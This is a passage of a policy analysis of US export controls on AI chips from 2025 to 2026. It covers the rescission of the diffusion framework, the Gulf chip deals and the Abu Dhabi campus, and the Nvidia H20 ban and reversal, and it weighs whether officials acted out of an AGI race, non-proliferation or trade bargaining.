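BIS's framework had much in common with Belfield's proposal. It offered chips in exchange for security and inspection, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and allowed most countries to use advanced models over the internet while restricting who could build or hold them. Its official reasons also fit the proposal, since they concern the spread of dangerous capabilities to many actors, including terrorists. But Belfield wanted an international body and safety tests that would also bind the United States. BIS, an agency of one of the competing countries, set its non-proliferation rules alone, required no safety tests, and made companies limit their ties to China.

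Someone can support non-proliferation without believing in AGI, because a model far short of AGI might still help an amateur make a chemical weapon. In a later example, from June 2026, the Commerce Department, by then under Trump, required Anthropic to get licences before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models, ostensibly to prevent cyber attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. The licence requirement went further than the 2025 rule, which did not restrict online use of models, and the stated reason was again a specific dangerous ability.

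Preparation for AGI remains a plausible reading of the framework. Of all the rules since 2022, it came closest to what one would expect under the closing-window view, because it covered large training clusters, rented compute and finished models. Ordinary technology denial explains it less well, since almost none of the countries under the caps were military rivals. But each feature that suggests an AGI motive also fits non-proliferation. The same officials may have had both motives, since they could fear both a Chinese lead and a terrorist with a stolen model.

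### A rule for the next administration

Biden's officials were willing to offend some 120 countries, including several allies, which could have helped to distinguish between these readings. Ordinary worries about China might not justify that, whereas the belief that AGI was a few years away might. In 2022 and 2023 the same White House had been reluctant to coerce just two governments, the Dutch and the Japanese, and it put both countries in the framework's top tier.

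But the Biden administration issued the framework in its last week. Allen said that the administration was not going to implement the rule and knew that it was leaving that to Trump's. Trump's officials would have to deal with the angry governments, process the licences and find the inspectors, and Farrell doubted that BIS had nearly enough people to do this. Biden's officials faced no further election and could recommend a very burdensome policy without bearing the consequences, so the framework is much weaker evidence of conviction than the same rule would have been in 2023.

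They did not expect the rule to be a mere gesture, however. BIS issued it so that it would take effect unless the next administration stopped it. Allen noted that Trump's first administration had set a precedent by putting the chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, after Trump lost the election. He also noted that Marco Rubio and Mike Waltz, Trump's choices for secretary of state and national security adviser, had both wanted tougher policies on China. Farrell thought Biden's officials might be trying to strengthen such people against those who wanted to let the industry sell freely. The law firm Gibson Dunn also advised clients, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), to prepare for the rule, because several agencies had worked on it and their concerns would outlast Biden's presidency.

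Outgoing officials, who would avoid most of the political consequences, chose to regulate the largest clusters and most advanced models everywhere when they could have simply tightened the ban on China again. That choice still suggests that by January 2025 they were seriously worried about what the next few generations of AI could do. It doesn't show how much they would have given up to act on that worry if they had expected to stay in office.

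## The May 2025 rescission and the Gulf chip deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion framework, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the Trump appointee who ran the agency, told its enforcement staff not to apply it, and BIS promised a replacement "in the future". Trump was visiting the Gulf that week. Within hours of the rescission, Nvidia and AMD announced major sales of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. The article also reported that the administration would negotiate access to chips country by country. The same week, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for an enormous AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

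The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the framework would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Both complaints had been made before. Brad Smith of Microsoft had said in January that his company could comply fully with the rule, but the week before the rescission he told a Senate hearing that it had signalled to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes a European Commission spokesman who welcomed the change and called EU countries an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

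BIS withdrew the framework's caps without arguing that AI was progressing more slowly than expected, or that keeping foreign clusters a year behind mattered less than Biden's officials had thought.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS had to publish a new rule to remove the framework from the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of agencies' binding rules, because a press release can't do that. A year later, BIS had not published one. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the office that audits the government for Congress, found that the Commerce Department had taken none of the steps required for a formal rescission. GAO also decided that the order not to enforce the framework was a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep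 checking their sales against the framework, because it was still legally in force and the government has five years to bring a case.

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a draft replacement to the White House office that reviews regulations, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relies on Reuters, describes the draft's terms. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, would have received quick approval. Buyers of more would have had to accept inspections by American officials. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have needed an agreement between governments and been required to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. An American official told Reuters that the proposal had never got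 beyond an early draft.

The formal rescission came on 16 November 2026, in a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips in overseas data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the rule abolished the country tiers and the scheme for validated data centres. BIS scheduled the rule to be published and take effect on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS had promised a replacement eighteen months earlier, and this rule was the closest it came to issuing one.

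On the closing-window view, the government should have decided sooner how much compute other countries could have, but some of the delay had ordinary causes. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) mentions heavy staff turnover at BIS and a long government shutdown. The administration also had little need for a new rule to make deals in the Gulf, because the older rules already required a licence for sales there.

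### The guidance on China

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. Guidance explains how an agency interprets its existing rules, so it can deter companies from a transaction, but it can't add a new licence requirement.

The first document concerned Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service a product that they know was made or supplied in violation of American export rules. BIS said it would presume that this applied to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, because Huawei had probably designed them with American software, or had them made on American machines, without the necessary licences. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS made an exception for companies that obtained a chip only to test it or take it apart.

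BIS initially used stronger language about Huawei's Ascend chips. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that using them "anywhere in the world" would violate American controls. BIS updated its press release on 16 May, and in the current text it only alerts companies to "the risks" of using the chips.

The Ascend guidance is consistent with both a technology-denial motive and a commercial one. It makes Huawei's chips harder to sell, and a data-centre owner in Southeast Asia who is afraid to buy from Huawei will probably buy from Nvidia or AMD.

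The second document dealt with training AI models for Chinese companies. A data centre in Malaysia that trained a model for a customer headquartered in China might need a licence to use its American chips this way, as might the exporter that sold it the chips and any American who helped. But they needed a licence only if they knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* notes that "knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to ask. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule.

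The guidance was stricter than BIS's earlier advice, but in one respect weaker than the framework. The framework would have required a licence to send a Chinese company the weights of any sufficiently large closed model, whatever its purpose. Under the guidance, a Chinese company could train an ordinary commercial chatbot on rented American chips and take the weights home. That would concern someone worried about a race to AGI much more than someone worried about weapons, because general-purpose models are the most likely route to AGI. As in 2022, though, the limits of BIS's legal powers may explain the guidance's emphasis on weapons.

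The third document listed 11 warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, and seven checks for sellers to make. The warning signs included a customer placing its first order only after the October 2022 ban, or giving a residential address for delivery.

### Looser rules for third countries

While BIS was warning companies about China, it dropped its plan to limit chip sales to most other countries. Most countries in the framework's middle tier now faced neither a licence requirement nor a cap. Sales to any company with a Chinese parent still required a licence, wherever the company operated. Sales to about 40 countries did too, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

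Singapore and Malaysia were among these countries, though Gregory Allen had described Singapore in January as a friendly country with a smuggling problem. BIS did not require licences for either until the November 2026 rule, when it cited a heightened risk of diversion, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Until then, BIS relied on sellers to notice the warning signs. Technology denial explains the guidance on China, but it doesn't easily explain leaving these routes open for eighteen months. An official who wanted to keep chips out of China could have dropped the caps on trusted partners and kept licence requirements for countries with smuggling problems.

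After the rescission, buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences, but BIS no longer had a published formula for how many chips they could buy, so the number became negotiable.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The Emirati company G42 was to lead the project with American partners. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) identifies the first gigawatt as Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. At full load, it would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centres did in 2025.

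Power can be converted roughly into chips. Assume, for illustration, that each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. One gigawatt would then run

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 710,000 H100s,

and the full campus about 3.6 million. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so the computing power would be greater than these numbers suggest.

The planned campus far exceeded what BIS had been willing to allow four months earlier. Under the framework, G42 could have had at most 320,000 H100s in the UAE by 2027, and ordinary licences could have added up to 100,000 for the whole country. Each validated cloud company could place no more than 7% of its computing power in one country, so these companies could have supplied the rest of the campus only if together they owned the equivalent of more than 40 million H100s.

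In return, the UAE promised to match its domestic spending on AI infrastructure with investment in the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, the licences that let Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip designer, supply the UAE and Saudi Arabia required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on AI infrastructure in the Gulf. The draft rule of February 2026 would have applied a similar condition to very large buyers elsewhere. The UAE also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in energy and manufacturing as well as AI.

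The Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, did not report the arrival of the first chips until May 2026, a year after the announcement. He said Washington had approved the export of "thousands" of chips in November 2025, and he expected the first 200 megawatts of the campus to start up "very soon" (Ata, *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*). In October 2026 that capacity was still due later that year, and it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

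Al Otaiba spoke of strict security safeguards "under joint oversight" with the United States. BIS gave more detail in July 2026, when it moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries. Chips sent there still require a licence unless the recipient is on a list of approved organisations. The list covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* reports that G42 and its affiliate Core42 were approved for only 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list.

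### Influence and electricity against control

Supporters of the deals make the American-stack argument, that countries which build on American chips will stay with American technology. Al Otaiba's speech gave this argument strong support. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We are not hedging." He also claimed that the campus could serve about half the world's population. He was speaking to an American audience while his country waited for more chips, so his words are better evidence of what Washington wanted to hear than of what the UAE will do in ten years.

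The stronger argument is about electricity. The National reports that projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and that connecting a new AI campus can take years. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. If American AI companies can't get enough power at home, a campus in Abu Dhabi lets them run chips that would otherwise sit idle.

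The case against the deals is that they put some of the world's most powerful computers where the United States has less control over them. Washington can refuse to license future shipments, but it can't easily recover chips already installed in another country. The UAE would gain influence over any American company that came to depend on the campus. BIS also abandoned the framework's control on model weights without replacing it.

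The campus is also vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April the Iranian military named Stargate as a target in a video. By September, according to a Reuters report cited by The National, the UAE was redesigning the 5-gigawatt campus as a network of smaller sites, with air defences and some facilities underground. Splitting up the campus could make it less useful for training large models, because training works best when the chips are close together.

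American companies' role in the campus addresses some of these objections. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in the first gigawatt, and most of the companies on the July 2026 list are American. Chips that an American company runs in Abu Dhabi are under more American control than chips sold outright to a foreign state. But the approved list also includes Emirati government agencies, so the policy does not always require American ownership.

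### Bargaining, or a search for power

The trade-bargaining view explains the deals well. Washington removed a general limit, kept the licence requirement that gave it something to bargain with, and asked each buyer for investment. Miller & Chevalier observe that the government increasingly used export controls as a tool of foreign policy rather than mainly for national security. Under the closing-window view, a government should be reluctant to trade away compute, yet Washington offered millions of chips' worth.

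An official who expected AGI within a few years might still have supported the Gulf deals. The UAE is not the rival in the AGI race, and the official might have thought that American companies needed far more electricity and money than they could find at home, and that the Gulf had both. The matching condition would have added to the appeal, because each dollar spent in Abu Dhabi would bring another for data centres in the United States. Biden's officials had wanted something similar when they proposed that American cloud companies keep at least half their computing power in the country.

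His reasoning depends on what is scarce. If American companies have chips they can't plug in, the campus adds to the computing power they can use. If there are too few chips, every chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one that could have gone to Texas. Nvidia's backlog of orders in January 2025 suggests that chips were the tighter limit then. By late 2026, according to The National, electricity was increasingly the constraint. An official who believed AGI was near could have foreseen this, but he would have needed to weigh it carefully. BIS's public explanation in May 2025 mentions neither electricity nor a shortage of chips.

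Records of who uses the campus would help distinguish the explanations. The agreements look like part of a race if they reserve most of the campus for American developers to train their best models, and like trade if the US government doesn't mind who rents the chips as long as the investment arrives. Al Otaiba's talk of serving half the world suggests he expects much of the campus to run finished models for customers, though a company can use the same chips for training.

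The kind of investment is also evidence of motive. A government racing for AGI would insist on power stations and data centres and would have little interest in unrelated factories. The reported licence condition covers AI infrastructure specifically, which fits both racing and bargaining. The $1.4 trillion promise covers so much else that it fits bargaining better.

The upgrade BIS gave the UAE in July 2026 seems to point partly to another motive, rewarding an ally. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, BIS justified the upgrade by citing the two countries' military partnership, including Emirati support for an operation called Epic Fury, and the UAE's promise to prevent diversion. Besides AI chips, the upgrade eased exports of military items, satellites and equipment for oil and gas production. It is weak evidence about May 2025, however, because a war had since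 given Washington new reasons to favor the UAE.

An offer that Washington refused would be more informative. Suppose a rich government agreed to the matching investment but insisted that its own company control the chips instead of an American one. Washington would probably accept if it mainly wanted money, but would have good reason to refuse if it were racing for AGI. A similar question arises with G42 and Core42, whose temporary approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. BIS will then have to decide how much it matters that an Emirati company holds the chips.

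## The Nvidia H20: banned in April 2025, allowed again in July

Washington traded chips for investment with Gulf governments that were not its rivals in AI, but Nvidia made the H20 for China. The Trump administration blocked the chip in April 2025 and promised in July to license it again. Two cabinet members then connected the reversal to trade talks with Beijing.

### The April licence requirement

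Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just under the October 2023 limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The news surprised investors. Earlier that week, according to Data Center Dynamics, other outlets had reported that the administration had dropped the idea of restricting the chip after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club.

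Nvidia at first expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in unsold chips and purchase commitments. The final charge was $4.5 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the ban, could not deliver another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. In August 2022, it had warned of losing $400 million in sales in a quarter, a twentieth of that $8 billion.

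The government's legal ground was the 2022 control on chips for Chinese supercomputers. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, a think-tank analysis that came out just before Nvidia disclosed the ban, had argued that H20 sales probably broke this rule already. By its estimate, about 2,700 H20s in one data centre make a supercomputer. Chinese technology companies had ordered some 1.3 million, for more than $16 billion, and to stay within the rule they would have had to spread them over

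1,300,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ 480 data centres.

No company would choose to do this, because AI chips are more useful together. The institute also suspected that Tencent, one of the buyers, had already trained a large model on an H20 cluster above the limit. It inferred this from the model's size and had no direct evidence of the cluster.

### Weak at training, strong at running models

The H20's low processing power makes it a poor chip for training, but it does better at running finished models, where processing power matters less. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation so far (the key-value cache) from memory, and it then does relatively little arithmetic with them. According to Somala's *Ban the H20*, chips spend so much time waiting for data that they typically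 use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity while generating text, compared with 30% to 50% in training.

The H20 can read 4.0 terabytes per second from its memory, and the H100 3.4. Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, which makes 70 gigabytes. If one person is using it, reading the weights for the next token takes

H20: 70 ÷ 4,000 = 17.5 milliseconds

H100: 70 ÷ 3,400 = 20.6 milliseconds.

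The arithmetic takes about half a millisecond on the H20 and less than a tenth of a millisecond on the H100, so it hardly affects the comparison. The H20 is about 18% faster in this example, close to the 20% advantage that Somala and the Institute for Progress both report.

The H20's advantage shrinks when a company serves many people at once, because a chip can fetch the weights once and use them for everyone's next token. In the same example, ignoring the cache, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. Long conversations help the H20 again, because the chip also has to read each user's cache from memory.

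This strength became more important in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers and tends to answer better when it writes more of them. A company can therefore use more inference to improve such a model's answers, as well as to serve more customers. Developers also use inference in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful attempts. The Institute for Progress concluded that inference chips had become important for building the best models, and that the export rules did not yet reflect this.

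Somala took the argument furthest. He expected AI systems to do more and more AI research. Because this research would also require inference, he thought a small advantage in inference could grow into a "potentially decisive" lead. Someone who accepts this has a closing-window reason to ban the H20.

The history of DeepSeek's R1 model supports the case for the ban less clearly. The Reuters journalist Stephen Nellis reported that Chinese companies ordered more H20s to meet demand for DeepSeek's models, and a House committee found that H20s had been "instrumental" in creating R1. But *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) attributes R1 to the H800, which BIS did not restrict until October 2023. If that is right, R1 mostly shows the consequences of restricting the H800 late.

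People who disagreed about the H20 were often measuring different things. By TPP, the Chinese order came to

1,300,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 195,000 H100s.

That is about four times what the diffusion framework would have allowed a friendly middle-tier country to import under ordinary licences. The same order was equivalent to more than 1.5 million H100s for running models under conditions that suit the H20.

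### Rare earths and design software

The ban on the H20 came at the start of a trade war. In April and May the US and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, according to the South China Morning Post. China also retaliated by making its exporters apply for licences to sell rare earths, and shipments stopped. China supplies about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. Gordon (2025) writes in *U.S.-China chip war* that the stoppage halted parts of American and European industry.

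Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in Geneva in May and agreed to lower tariffs temporarily. Rare-earth magnets were part of the understanding, but Bessent later said they had not flowed as fast as before (interview in Grabien's *Secretary Bessent*). In late May the United States blocked exports to China of chip-design software, aircraft parts and some chemicals. Engineers need such software to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip. In June the two sides met again in London and agreed on a framework that covered rare earths and technology controls. The United States lifted the software curbs in July.

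American officials said they needed these agreements to get the magnets shipped. Washington therefore clearly used the software curbs as leverage. An official who wanted to hold back China's chip designers would have been reluctant to lift the restriction, yet it lasted only weeks. The administration similarly imposed curbs on aircraft parts by late May, then agreed in the talks to scale them back.

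### The July assurance

Huang had lobbied against the H20 ban since April. He testified before Congress and found an ally in David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, according to Business Standard's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Meets With Trump Ahead of CEO’s China Trip* (2025) reported that he met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. AMD said the Commerce Department would review its licence applications for the MI308, a similar chip.

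Officials began to explain the decision the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave one reason to Reuters (published in Malay Mail) and another on television (reported in Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*). Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes Sacks. Trump gave his own explanation a month later, quoted in Wired's *Why Trump Flip-Flopped on Nvidia Selling H20 Chips to China*. The table also includes what Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress in June.

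| Official | Date | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 12 June | BIS imposes controls for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and not to gain leverage in trade talks |
| Lutnick, to Reuters | 15 July | "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" |
| Lutnick, on CNBC | 15 July | The H20 is only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, and selling it keeps Chinese developers on American technology |
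| Bessent | 15 July | The control was a "negotiating chip" in Geneva and London, part of a "mosaic" |
| Sacks | July | The H20 is a "heavily deprecated chip" |
| Trump | 11 August | The H20 is "obsolete" but still has a market, so "we negotiated a little deal" |

Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the House China and foreign affairs committees, wrote to Lutnick that his and Bessent's remarks contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They argued that either the administration was now letting China buy a dangerous chip or it had banned the chip in April to gain leverage.

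The contradiction is less complete than they claimed. Kessler had answered a question about why BIS imposed controls. BIS could have banned the H20 for security reasons, and the White House could then have decided to trade the ban away. But Bessent said officials had used the control in Geneva, a month after the ban, so it was purely a security measure only briefly, if at all.

### A concession, a favour or a policy

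Lutnick and Bessent both described allowing H20 sales again as a concession to China. Their accounts carry some weight because they ran the two departments closest to the matter, and Lutnick said the United States had received magnets in return. But both men had to defend an unpopular decision, which gave them a reason to present it as a trade rather than a favour to a company.

The timing somewhat supports the idea of a favour. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks cite a New York Times report that Trump had decided by the end of his hour with Huang. By then, the US and Chinese governments had been carrying out the London framework for weeks. If Washington had already promised the H20 in London, Huang should not have needed to persuade the president in July. Perhaps the framework let Washington choose when to act, or officials cited the magnets afterwards as a justification. The public record doesn't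 settle this. Most likely, the talks had made the ban negotiable and Huang's visit determined when it ended.

The third possibility is that officials allowed H20 sales because they thought it was good policy. Huang had pressed the American-stack argument, and Lutnick repeated it on CNBC, saying that Washington wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that China would keep buying American chips. Sullivan had rejected this sliding-scale approach in 2022 in favor of the largest possible lead, an aim that officials abandoned when they allowed the sales.

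Even some opponents of the sale accepted a limit that would rise as Chinese chips improved. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed setting it just above what Chinese companies could make for themselves, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). He disagreed with Lutnick about how good Chinese chips were. Bessent claimed that Huawei and others already had an equivalent to the H20. Moolenaar replied that the H20 was far better than anything available in quantity in China.

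The evidence from April supports Moolenaar. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of the H100's performance in running models, and therefore roughly half the H20's. It also estimated that Huawei had enough parts to make about a million of these chips, with many of the parts obtained through shell companies in violation of American rules. Lutnick's own principle therefore implied selling China a weaker chip than the H20, unless he expected Huawei to improve quickly.

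### The former officials' letter and Nvidia's case

On 28 July twenty former officials and policy experts urged Lutnick to restore the ban, in a letter on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). They included Matt Pottinger and David Feith, who had served in Trump's first administration, and Liza Tobin, who had served on the National Security Council. They called the H20 a "potent accelerator" of China's most advanced AI and stressed its strength in inference. They fully expected the Chinese army to use the chips and the models that ran on them, because of military-civil fusion. They also warned that other countries would conclude that American controls were negotiable.

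Opponents of the sales made an economic objection, that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone. An H20 uses many of the same components and factories as the newer Blackwell chips, which American companies were waiting months to receive, so production for China would leave fewer for the United States. This is a good argument against making more H20s, but it does not apply to the finished ones in Nvidia's warehouses, which the company had just written off and which nobody could turn into Blackwells.

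The signatories wrote about autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions. They didn't mention AGI or set a date by which the competition would be over. Some of them may have expected AGI soon, but they evidently thought the military argument was more likely to persuade the Commerce Department.

Nvidia's case for selling the chip was mainly about software. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips, and Huang feared that Nvidia would lose this position if Chinese developers had to turn to Huawei. Colette Kress, the finance chief, told investors that Nvidia designed its products for "beneficial commercial use" and that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy. CRN Asia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang decries US export curbs* reports that in May she had noted the Biden administration's approval of the H20.

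None of this addresses the concern about the Chinese army, since a chip designed for commercial use can run a military model equally well. The point about Huawei is stronger, but it depends on supply. If Huawei could make only a fraction of the chips China wanted, it would sell them all whether or not Nvidia returned. H20 sales would then add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei, at least until Huawei could expand. Nvidia might still keep developers used to its software in the meantime.

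### Fifteen per cent for the government

On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China in exchange for export licences. Khushboo Razdan of the South China Morning Post reported that Trump said he had negotiated personally with Huang. Trump also suggested that day that he might allow a weakened version of Blackwell. Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government could extend to other industries.

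The legal basis for the 15% payment was doubtful. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. The administration might reply that the chips are made in Taiwan and so never leave an American state, or that Nvidia agreed to pay, though a company that can't get a licence without paying has little choice. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia also warned in a filing that any such request might expose it to lawsuits, according to Fortune (2025).

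The money was too small to explain the reversal. Kress thought that Nvidia might ship between $2 billion and $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if political obstacles disappeared. The government's share would have been

15% × $2 billion to $5 billion = $300 million to $750 million,

which is very little in a federal budget of about $7 trillion a year. Trump had also promised the licences about four weeks before the revenue deal. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst quoted by Gordon, regarded the payment as an add-on to a decision that came out of the trade talks. The payment does show how Trump thought about licences. He was prepared to put a price on a security control once he had decided to relax it.

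### Beijing discourages purchases

Chinese companies rushed to order H20s after the July announcement, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Chinese regulators, however, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 posed security risks, after an American official had suggested that the company's chips might carry location tracking to prevent smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips had "kill switches and back doors". In August, a social media account linked to state television called the H20 neither advanced nor safe, and officials warned companies against using Nvidia's chips for government-related work.

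By 27 August, Washington had granted licences for a few Chinese customers, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them and left such sales out of its forecast. By December, Huang was telling reporters that China would not accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer the most competitive ones it could, according to Fortune (2025).

Beijing's coolness toward the H20 fits poorly with the account that Lutnick and Bessent gave. A government that had just traded its magnets for access to the chip would not normally discourage its use. Beijing may never have asked for this particular chip, and Washington may have overestimated its value. Or Beijing may have wanted its companies to have the option while it steered state business to Huawei and held out for something better. In either case, the evidence about American motives is what US officials believed they were giving away.

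### What each side gave

Each side mostly reversed measures it had recently imposed. China resumed exports of rare earths that it had sold freely until the spring. The United States dropped its new curbs on design software and aircraft parts and, if Lutnick is right, lifted the H20 ban as part of the same exchange. Both governments also lowered tariffs.

The H20 reversal supports the trade-bargaining view more strongly than any earlier decision. Around the 2023 Woodside summit, Biden's only concession on export controls was to remove a police institute from the Entity List. In 2025 the US allowed sales of AI chips themselves to China, its main rival, and the commerce secretary said publicly what the US had received in return. By contrast, an official who believed in AGI could have defended the Gulf deals by arguing that the chips would stay mostly under American control.

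The reversal only returned the H20 to roughly the position it had held under Biden, with a licence requirement added, and the bans on the H100 and Blackwell remained. The United States was also under pressure because carmakers and arms manufacturers needed rare-earth magnets. Even an official convinced that AGI was near might have given up a second-rate chip to keep factories running. Biden's officials had kept their controls when China cut off gallium and germanium in December 2024, but they were about to leave office and the shortage was less painful. The H20 decision shows that Trump's administration would not accept a halt in rare earths to keep this chip from China, but it is weaker evidence about what the administration would have accepted to protect the best chips.

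### Was the chip too weak to matter?

If officials sincerely thought the H20 was unimportant, their willingness to sell it is weak evidence about whether they believed in AGI. Lutnick, Sacks and Trump all belittled the chip. Leicht makes the best case for its unimportance in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. He calls the H20 a chip "for deployment, not development", because a country that can import only H20s still lacks the hardware to build a competitive frontier model. In his view, US policy before the April ban was to keep China from building such models, not to hold back its growth in general, so lifting the ban was a return to established policy.

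An official could hold this position and still expect AGI within a few years if he thought training would decide the race. He could even see the H20 as an ideal thing to trade, because it could be valuable to Beijing even if it was unimportant to him. Chinese internet companies ordered $16 billion worth of the chips, which would mostly help them serve their customers.

Reasoning models had made the distinction between deployment and development less clear by July 2025, which weakens this reading. DeepSeek had released R1 six months earlier, and the administration had banned the H20 three months after that. Officials who took the AGI race seriously should at least have explained why inference did not matter after all. Those who defended the sale instead compared the H20 with Nvidia's other products. That comparison matters commercially, but the H20 could be Nvidia's fourth-best chip and still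 be the best one a Chinese company could buy in large numbers. Trump's interest in selling a weakened Blackwell also suggests that he was not relying on a careful distinction between deployment and development.

### What the April ban shows

The April ban fits the closing-window view better than most earlier rules. It reached a chip whose main strength was inference, just as inference was becoming important to AI development. The new administration acted within three months of taking office, whereas the Biden administration had left the H20 on sale for more than a year. The ban also cost Nvidia far more than the first one had. Anthropic welcomed it for closing-window reasons. It expected powerful AI perhaps by 2027, thought that the first nation to develop it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", and urged the government to use export controls immediately, while China's own chips were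 still inferior.

The aim of denying China advanced technology is enough to explain the ban, without an AGI-race motive. The administration cited the risk that the chips would be used in supercomputers, an ordinary concern about military technology that had been in the rules since 2022. Moolenaar connected the ban with his committee's April report on DeepSeek. Former Biden officials have said they too would eventually have restricted the H20, but did not cite AGI as the reason.

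Bessent's remark raises the possibility that the ban was leverage from the beginning. The notice to Nvidia came as the tariff war was escalating, which fits that explanation. But officials told Nvidia on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, which would be odd if they hoped to lift it soon. The administration may also have had no settled plan. Paul Triolo, the analyst who blames belief in an AGI race for Biden's controls, said in July 2025 that there was "no real leadership on this issue" in Trump's White House.

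The ban lasted 96 days, from the notice to Nvidia until the company announced that licences were coming. If the New York Times is right, the president set aside his own officials' ban in July 2025 during an hour-long meeting with Nvidia's chief executive. In 2023, by contrast, the White House had overruled the Commerce Department to stop Nvidia from selling a chip much like the A800.

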